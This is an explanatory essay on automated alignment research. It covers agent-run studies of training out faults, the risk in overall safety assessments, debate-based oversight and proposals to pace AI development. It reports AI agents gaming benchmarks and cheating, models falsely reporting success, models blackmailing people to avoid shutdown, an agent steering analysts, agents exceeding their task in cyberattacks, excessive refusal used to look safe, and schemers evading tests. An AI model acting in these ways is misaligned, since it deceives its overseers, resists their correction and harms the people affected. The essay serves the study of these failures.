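The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others retrained repeatedly with different random settings and kept the run that scored highest by chance, or worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

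Some of these tricks produced correct answers. But the experiment was meant to study how a weak teacher can train a strong student, and a method that ignores the teacher provides no evidence about that.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and changed the setup, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten or fewer in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had already removed some obvious shortcuts from the data and used the chat questions for the main search because those were harder to game.

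They had also written test questions that differed from the training questions, a standard way to catch a method that has only learned the quirks of its training data. These questions didn't reliably catch the shortcuts, because the same patterns often held in them. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Anthropic adds that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

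### Ten known failures

In August, Anthropic published the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten faults that models already show, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score and try again.

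Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve every benchmark. For example, a method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 47%, but its geometric mean is

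(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.33

or 33%. If it had made no progress on one of the three, it would have scored zero.

Chen's team took more precautions against gaming than the April team. Agents never saw the test questions and couldn't open the files containing a separate benchmark for each fault. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and another AI system checked the code against the paper. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in invented situations and a third grades the tested model's worst behaviour. Nobody used the Petri results to choose which methods to report, so they were a cleaner test than the benchmarks.

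Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also did better in almost every Petri comparison and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much stronger evidence than the April transfer tests, although the main experiments all began with models of seven billion parameters or fewer.

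A smaller experiment came closer to the situation developers care about, in which a weaker system helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. But this time the agent was working directly to improve the Petri score, so the score was no longer an independent check. The comparison also covered only the ten faults, while developers train a released model for many other purposes.

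Despite the precautions, some agents cheated. An AI monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, so it could have missed an agent that didn't. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not be true of future models.

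Other users have had the same problem with repeated submissions. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes asking Claude to write a program that redraws pictures using polygons. Hoping to remove the reason to chase lucky results, the commenter told Claude that its true score would come from a set of pictures it would never get feedback on.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

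Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods. These participants had worked in the field for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

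In Anthropic's chart for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The first figure averages the agents' best results over several runs, but the second averages all the human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Luck explains part of that lead, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. Suppose that random error in the tests shifts each method's score by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation). If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be too high by

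2.65 × 4 ≈ 11 percentage points

The best of six human ideas would benefit from luck too, but only by about 5 points. A difference of 6 points can't explain a gap between 85% and 20%, but it could be a noticeable part of the lead over the best human idea. The hidden benchmark and Petri help here because a method that was lucky the first time would probably not be lucky again.

The larger problem with the comparison is that the humans had to predict what would work and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents could try a method, see its score and change it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether Claude has better research judgment than the humans. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those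 methods.

The search was also cheap. For $960, not counting the computer chips, a laboratory could run five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each and get about 150 attempts, each with a result. One idea from a human researcher took eight hours, which cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In another test, 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas reached scores similar to those of 30 runs that started without one. Giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea didn't help either. Their methods varied more at first than those of teams that shared one human idea, but that difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In April, by contrast, varied starting points had helped a lot. The August agents began with a survey of published research, which may have made further suggestions less valuable. Because of the survey, they were also using human ideas all along.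 On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods built on one published technique.

### How much depended on the choice of benchmarks

Both teams picked problems that a machine could score. Anthropic calls the April problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success. For the August study, Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks. They also considered such work safer to automate than research where people might not notice an agent's mistakes, a risk the AI Security Institute's researchers had warned about. These were largely what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" problems. The benchmarks still had to measure the right thing, and several of the August results show how easily they could have measured the wrong one.

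One team of agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other 11.9% worse. Three more teams, each working on a single benchmark for harmful requests, also made almost no progress on benchmarks they hadn't used. The success of the main experiments therefore depended on people choosing several sufficiently different tests.

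Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit. For two faults, the researchers used Petri on methods from different places in the ranking. It grades behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
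| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in the audit came by the middle of the ranking. Agents that kept raising their benchmark scores after that gained little or nothing more. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that nothing more could be learned from the benchmarks or that the small models couldn't behave much better. Four methods per fault are too few to tell which is right. One method at the bottom of the ranking improved the benchmark scores slightly but left the model more deceptive than before training.

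The agents could also raise their safety scores by making models less useful. In a week-long run on a larger model, the top-scoring version reached 48 on a combined measure of ten kinds of behaviour, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. They had added a check for this beforehand because refusing is the easiest way to seem safe. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6.

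The main study's checks on general ability were looser. The selected methods made all ten models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. These declines passed the check because it had too few test questions to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

### What was left for people to judge

In the April study, people set the research directions, chose the problem, built the datasets, hid the answers and decided which high scores were cheating. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, described only the first of these, setting research directions, as "the only meaningful role a human played". The August study suggests that agents may already need less help with directions, at least when they can read the literature and get a score every half hour. They would find it harder to do without people to decide what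 the score should measure.

In April, Anthropic similarly suggested that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Agents can work on evaluation too, but early results suggest that they still benefit from human direction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for AI research agents. With no human direction, the model produced tasks so easy that it scored about 90 out of 100 on them. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 84 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 43.5 when a person had written detailed instructions and chosen the sources. AI reviewers had checked that the harder tasks were valid and solvable.

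These figures are rough, because detailed direction made a smaller difference on another benchmark and only one run had no direction at all. Li and colleagues expect models to need less human help as they improve. For now, people seem to help most with the part of the work that the value of all later scores depends on.

People also have to judge what a result implies for more capable systems. The April experiment used a small model as the teacher, in place of a human supervisor. A small model's mistakes may differ from a person's, and the student, unlike a scheming system, had no apparent reason to deceive its teacher. Even a high PGR score can't show how well this setup represents humans supervising a superintelligence.

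The revision of the August study shows how this judgment can change without new data. The first version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. The revised title refers only to "well-characterized" failures, and the text now says that "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" decide. The headline results stayed the same. The revision is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

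Even when a judgment is left to people, an AI agent can influence it. In an Anthropic experiment published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts used Claude to study whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme. They made four choices, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly determined which option Claude would favour. The analysts picked that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without Claude's influence, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Most later repeated Claude's arguments, but only 15% mentioned that they came from Claude.

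The researchers had deliberately given the agent strong preferences, and analysts who used it worked faster and made fewer serious mistakes. But if alignment researchers respond the same way, an agent could influence the choice of benchmark as well as the search for a high score.

### Whether cheap trials can replace research judgment

Many AI researchers believe that models lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that the sheer number of attempts might make up for this. Suppose an experienced researcher's idea has a 20% chance of working and an agent's has only a 2% chance. If the agents make 150 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

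1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

so the agents are much more likely to end up with a good method. The April results fit this explanation, since several directions that the researchers had expected to fail turned out well. Wen and colleagues even ask whether researchers need taste at all, or only a diverse set of ideas.

The August study gives less support to the idea that diversity helps. The agents usually converged on one kind of method for each fault, and those that explored more widely didn't do better. Their attempts were also far from independent, so the 95% figure is too high. The agents seem to have benefited most from being able to try something, see the result within an hour or so and improve on it. This is the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for expert intuition, and the agents got far more of it than a human researcher usually would.

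This advantage shrinks as trials become slower. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 hours on one chip. If each trial took six months, 150 of them would take 75 years one after another, or would need 150 teams working at once. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so research on those faults would get fewer attempts. They suggest training a system to predict which experiments are worth running. That would again require research judgment, though an AI system might supply it.

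The other reading of the two studies is that success on problems with a score is weak evidence of success on problems without one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had beaten the 28 researchers' ideas. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then judged the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

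The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had suggested directions much like those the authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They stopped after spending less than half of their budget for AI use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems along the way, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewers' feedback was criticism that the agents had to interpret, rather than a score they could raise.

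Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The result held up when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Developers have since released stronger models, so the study is better evidence of a gap between the two kinds of research than of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

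*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) offers a reason for the gap. It tested twelve models on 64 software and research tasks. The models succeeded on 89% of the software tasks and 49% of the research tasks when every requirement was written down. When they had to infer some of the requirements, eight leading models kept 56% to 81% of their full score on software but only 30% to 66% on research. A program that breaks an unstated requirement often fails in a way the agent can see, whereas an experiment that lacks a proper comparison group will still run and produce a number.

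Both readings can be right about different kinds of work. The studies are good evidence that agents can cheaply reduce a known fault when people have several sound tests for it. They don't show that agents can recognise a fault nobody has a test for, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark the agents would have nothing to improve. As a partial remedy, they propose training a system to predict the new faults of each generation of models from what developers knew about the previous generation. Past generations would provide the training examples, and each new model would test the predictions. But researchers could score the predictions only against faults someone had found, so a fault that a model hid would count as absent.

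## Judging from research whether the next AI system is safe

Anthropic's agents could test a remedy for a single fault in half an hour, but a developer that wants to release a new system has to judge whether the research as a whole gives enough reason to trust it. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgment an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely it is that the system isn't scheming. It could be a long structured argument, a risk report or one researcher's opinion. They argue that the assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if no AI system involved in the research was scheming.

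### One generation assesses the next

In the proposed programme, developers start with an AI agent, Agent 0, that really isn't scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers to study how to align a slightly more capable successor, Agent 1, and to assess it. If the assessment is good enough, the developers release Agent 1, whose copies help to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. Each assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it.

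Early on, people choose the research directions and write the assessments, while agents run experiments and build tests. Later, agents also invent the methods and the measures of success, and they write more and more of the assessments. People then mostly decide what to fund and review the results, as a funding agency does. NIH review panels did only slightly better than chance at ranking proposals that were all good.

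Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research could look convincing but contain an error nobody has noticed, so that developers release a misaligned system believing it is safe. They set aside two other ways the programme can fail. An agent may sabotage the research, or nobody may find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developers know it and can stop.

### What a passed test shows

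One of the two hardest judgments is how much a test result reveals about whether an advanced system would turn against its developers if it had the chance. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers measure proxies, such as how honestly the system answers test questions, what patterns appear in its internal activity, or how well a training method works on small models that they have deliberately taught to misbehave.

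How much passing a safety test should raise confidence in a system depends on how often a scheming system would pass the same test. If a safe system passes 80% of the time and a scheming one 40%, a pass doubles the odds that the system is safe. If a scheming system can tell that it is being tested and behaves well, it also passes 80% of the time, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Researchers can't tell from the pass alone whether the scheming system's rate is 40% or 80%.

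Researchers have tried to weigh such evidence formally. Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, based partly on tests of stealth and situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances). A later analysis found that these tests only weakly confirmed the claims that matter in real use, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

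Tests can miss rare faults even when they measure the right thing. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million tasks a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that no benchmark of practical size can certify failure rates below some level, and that developers will need other kinds of evidence. It also argues that safety benchmarks have some value, since attacks on models in testing have exposed real weaknesses.

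### Ten studies that share an assumption

The other hard judgment is how to combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

Some numbers show how much this matters. Each study passes with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, and before the studies both possibilities are equally likely. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten pass is

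0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074 for a safe system

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 for a scheming system

After ten passes, the chance that the system is scheming is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.1074) ≈ 0.1%

Now add a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that in this case even a scheming system passes each study with probability 0.8. Nothing changes for a safe system. For a scheming system, the chance of ten passes becomes

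0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0215 = 0.0216

and the chance that the system is scheming is

0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.1074) ≈ 17%

Someone who overlooked the assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, although none of the ten studies contains a mistake. More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies, all passed | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
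|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

The risk can't fall below 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, however many studies pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a similar general rule. Each source of evidence would have a limit on how much confidence it can support, and an assessment that claimed more would be unsound. But its authors haven't worked out how to combine the limits for different kinds of evidence, such as test results and expert opinion, and they aren't sure the idea will work in real assessments.

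Choosing studies better helps much more than adding studies. Suppose five of the ten studies depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being false. Ten passes then bring the risk down to about 5%. If researchers instead test the single shared assumption and cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, ten passes bring the risk down to about 2%. But they can do either only if they have noticed the assumption.

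Checking pairs of papers for common weaknesses can miss dependence across a larger group. Suppose three papers each have an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them are independent, yet the chance that all three are wrong is 1/4, not the 1/8 that full independence would imply. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training to keep its aims, every paper that relied on this being impossible fails at the same time.

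Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing tools from safety engineering, such as Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of how claims and evidence depend on one another, with a probability attached to each link. In the example, a network would produce the 17% figure if it included the shared assumption, but 0.1% if nobody thought to include it.

### Why reviewers may miss an AI system's mistakes

Human researchers make these mistakes too, and some go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find.

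The first difficulty is *optimisation pressure*. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook. For example, if 1,000 papers contain 90 obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, reviewers catch 82 flaws and miss 18. If training then removes 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, nine of each remain, and reviewers catch half of the remaining flaws instead of 82%. They now miss nine flaws rather than 18, but this improvement would disappear if agents also learned new subtle flaws that happened to please reviewers.

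Agents may also make *alien mistakes* that a human colleague wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer may not think to look. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very faint clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check.

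Copies of one model are also likely to have *correlated* blind spots, because they share weights, training and data. A reader's comment on Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, similarly argues that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field staffed by one model would lose this protection. The commenter adds that nobody can separate out and check all the small judgments that go into a piece of research. Disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees made each look unreliable, but it also showed that their reviewers weren't all making the same mistake, as copies of one model might.

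The volume of AI research makes hidden connections between papers harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to work fast. It also makes selective reporting easier. The scheming system in the example passes 40% of its studies, so 25 studies would produce about ten passes. If only those ten reached the assessment, the system would appear to have passed every study.

Finally, a solution for superintelligence might use concepts people don't have, and so rest on *arguments they can't follow*. A computer-checked proof in mathematics can also be too long for anyone to read, but a short program can verify every step. No such program exists for an argument that a system will stay honest.

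These reasons don't have equal support. Anthropic's agents kept finding ways to score well without solving the problem, which is already evidence of optimisation pressure. Other models misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People could catch these errors fairly easily, and nobody has yet shown that errors become invisible as models improve. Shared errors are also easier to trace than scattered ones, because once somebody finds one in a paper, they know what to look for in the others.

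### Tests too dangerous to run

Most fields can survive undetected errors because later work exposes them. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments and theories undermined it, and the error did no harm in the meantime. The direct test of whether a very powerful AI system is aligned is to release it and see what it does, which could kill people if it is misaligned.

Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it is deadly, but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what it does to people. Griffin, who wrote the note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thinks research on making AI more capable has many options between these extremes. It may be hard to tell whether an idea for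 training a model is good, but if it is, benchmark scores will eventually rise. Even the effects of advice on company culture might show up in profits. Trying these things carries some financial and legal risk, but a company can usually make several attempts.

Alignment may have no such middle ground. Developers can't release a hostile superintelligence and correct its training after the catastrophe. They can safely reward research that looks good to reviewers, but that would encourage the errors that reviewers miss. Griffin claims only that the measurements involved in making AI more capable are fairly safe, not that making it more capable is safe.

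The contrast is weaker for present systems. Developers can safely measure sycophancy and many kinds of deception, and they can learn directly from a released chatbot that flatters its users, with tolerable harm. Tests of capability can also go wrong. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was alarmed by an experiment involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. But the contrast should grow with capability, because the most important faults would appear only in a system able to do great harm.

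Griffin thinks the outcome depends on whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. If automation speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research because capabilities research has safer feedback, alignment research could come too late even if the problem is solvable.

### Training on tasks that people can check

Without safe trial and error, agents have to judge well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train them to do so. One is *generalisation*, which means training agents on tasks people can check and hoping the skill carries over to tasks people can't.

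Developers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions. Both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But the training teaches the agent only how models behave in those tests, and it will become good at predicting their results even if the tests measure honesty badly.

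Models already write well, but this doesn't support some people's expectation that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will be enough. Although good writing has no clear criteria, people can easily recognize it, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Models have probably learned to write from human feedback on similar tasks, so their success isn't evidence of transfer to tasks where human feedback is wrong.

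The studies described earlier do show some transfer. The system that predicted which research idea would win did worse on unpublished ideas than on published ones, but it was still right more than half the time. The best teaching method that Anthropic's agents found on chat questions also worked on mathematics and, less well, on code. In both cases, performance dropped on tasks less like the training examples, and researchers could measure the drop only because they had the answers.

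Researchers who lack the answers need either a theory that predicts when skills transfer or a better way to judge the final task. Bowkis and colleagues propose gathering evidence from research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. Researchers could train models on different proxies and see which proxy produced the best judgments about those projects. The plan is practical, and using older models would make more projects available. Researchers would learn which training improves scientific judgment in general, but they would learn less about detecting a hidden aim, unless the projects included cases in which researchers had eventually found one.

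### Judging with the help of AI

The other remedy, *scalable oversight*, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. If an argument has 1,000 steps, the judge needs to check only the step that the opposing system disputes.

Debate has done fairly well in experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several that compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) extends this to training, where the judge's verdicts become the rewards for a stronger model.

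A test of such training, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), found that debate made it harder for a model to win rewards by fooling its judge. But accuracy levelled off below what training on known correct answers achieved, and the method needed more training. The researchers had to restrict what the debaters could do, because they expect that debaters would otherwise learn to exploit the judge. They also warn that results may differ on tasks with ambiguous answers, and that their judge and debaters were more alike than a person and a superhuman AI would be.

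Oversight also seems to get harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Even honest debaters can mislead a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence can change how people interpret it. The judge could decide the current question correctly but form a false impression that affects their next verdict.

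Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts of their own about splitting up a fuzzy task. First, some of the pieces are usually still fuzzy. A judge may still have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model is to the next agent, and experts may disagree about that. Splitting helps if each piece is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Second, the pieces of a safety assessment are correlated probabilities, and existing methods don't cover how to combine them.

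A critic in a debate could help the judge a great deal by pointing out the assumption that the ten studies share. But the debaters might then disagree about whether that assumption has a 20% or a 2% chance of being false, and the risk of scheming is 17% in the first case and 2% in the second. The judge can't settle this disagreement by checking a single step.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* derives guarantees for a person who questions an AI system, but somebody has to supply two numbers for each use: how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one round of checking at most 15% of the time. Nobody yet knows these numbers for a question such as how relevant an experiment is.

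Leike's team at Anthropic has worked on these methods. He writes that the company's oversight research focused for much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, where the methods matter most, but made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so there was nothing for the methods to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the evidence people have to combine. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers would score it on how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Reviewers could then read everything that mattered. But if the original research rested on a false assumption, a faithful summary would repeat it and still get a high score. They propose a more direct test in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers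 and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

### Small steps and weaker systems

Even so, Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been. He still favors his 2022 plan, which is to build a model that can do alignment research rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. He thinks alignment researchers will be able to understand that model's work because it is in their own field. He also expects current models to grow into this role gradually, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way.

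Leike's evidence comes mostly from automated audits like those Anthropic's researchers ran with Petri. Successive Claude models did markedly better on these audits between May and November 2025. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid shutdown, and a modest amount of new training data reduced this kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing. Leike thinks only a little of the progress came from models noticing that they were being tested. His reason is that Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, and the final model was both less suspicious and better behaved.

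This is good evidence that developers can correct faults they can see. But Leike calls the present situation "easy mode", because people can still understand what models do, and he considers superintelligence an unsolved problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have been better aligned, but that alignment hasn't improved fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

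Leike would make up for models' weaker judgment by letting them try many things and repeat the most interesting results. Repetition would expose flukes but not a false assumption, because it only adds more studies, like going from ten to 100 in the worked example's table.

Some optimists rely on the steps between generations of AI systems being small. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that some present models are already good "to their core" and that each generation can help align the next. No system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself, and more AI labour would be available for checking as the systems became more capable. His opponent replies that people may get only one chance and that present methods are too weak for much stronger systems.

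If each generation of models can handle tasks twice as long as the last, the ratio between generations stays the same, but the difference grows from four hours to eight and then to sixteen. An older model might check an eight-hour task in two four-hour halves. If it has an independent 90% chance of judging each half correctly, it has an 81% chance of judging both correctly. It could also miss an error in how the halves fit together.

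Risks also add up over many steps. If each handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a failure. Optimists dispute the second assumption because they expect no single new model to be powerful enough to take over, so a misaligned one could be caught and corrected. Pessimists answer that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over if it could quietly pass its aims on to the successor it was helping to build.

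Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers can learn from weaker systems, and most of the projects they propose would do so. But they question how far those lessons apply to stronger systems. Today's misaligned models often write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive, so methods that catch them may not catch a more careful successor.

### Sixty to ninety days

Both sides want more time for this research. In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He also described present models as a rich source of insight into what can go wrong.

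In November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend it. For now, Anthropic is imposing a 14-day wait on itself.

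Developers can learn a good deal in 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's agents completed their searches in a week or less, and the researchers who tested human and AI ideas finished within about three months. A company could therefore run thousands of audits on a new model, try several fixes for each fault, and have outsiders repeat the most important experiments.

An AI company could not find out from its track record alone whether its safety assessments are reliable. Suppose it always concludes that the risk of scheming is below 1%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, it would need 299 models in a row that turned out not to be scheming, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. That would take 49 years at one new model every 60 days, or about 74 years at one every 90 days. Even then, the record would be evidence only if people could tell afterwards which models had been scheming.

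In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's wait is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. The longer wait comes close to the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei wanted. In practice it would delay progress by less, because a company could keep using its previous model in the meantime. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

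How much a delay helps also depends on the kind of problem. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Once someone finds a security hole, an engineer can demonstrate it and confirm the repair. There is no such clear signal when a hundred safety papers share a false assumption, and another six weeks of similar papers would only make their conclusion seem better supported.

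Outside evaluators might notice an assumption that a company's own staff take for granted, though less reliably if they use the same AI models for their analysis. They could then test some assumptions during the wait. If the studies assume that a model can't recognise a test, researchers can give it a mixture of tests and real tasks and see whether it can tell them apart, unless it hides the ability. But if the studies assume that a model's successors will keep its aims as they become more capable, the evidence has to come from those successors, which the wait is meant to delay.
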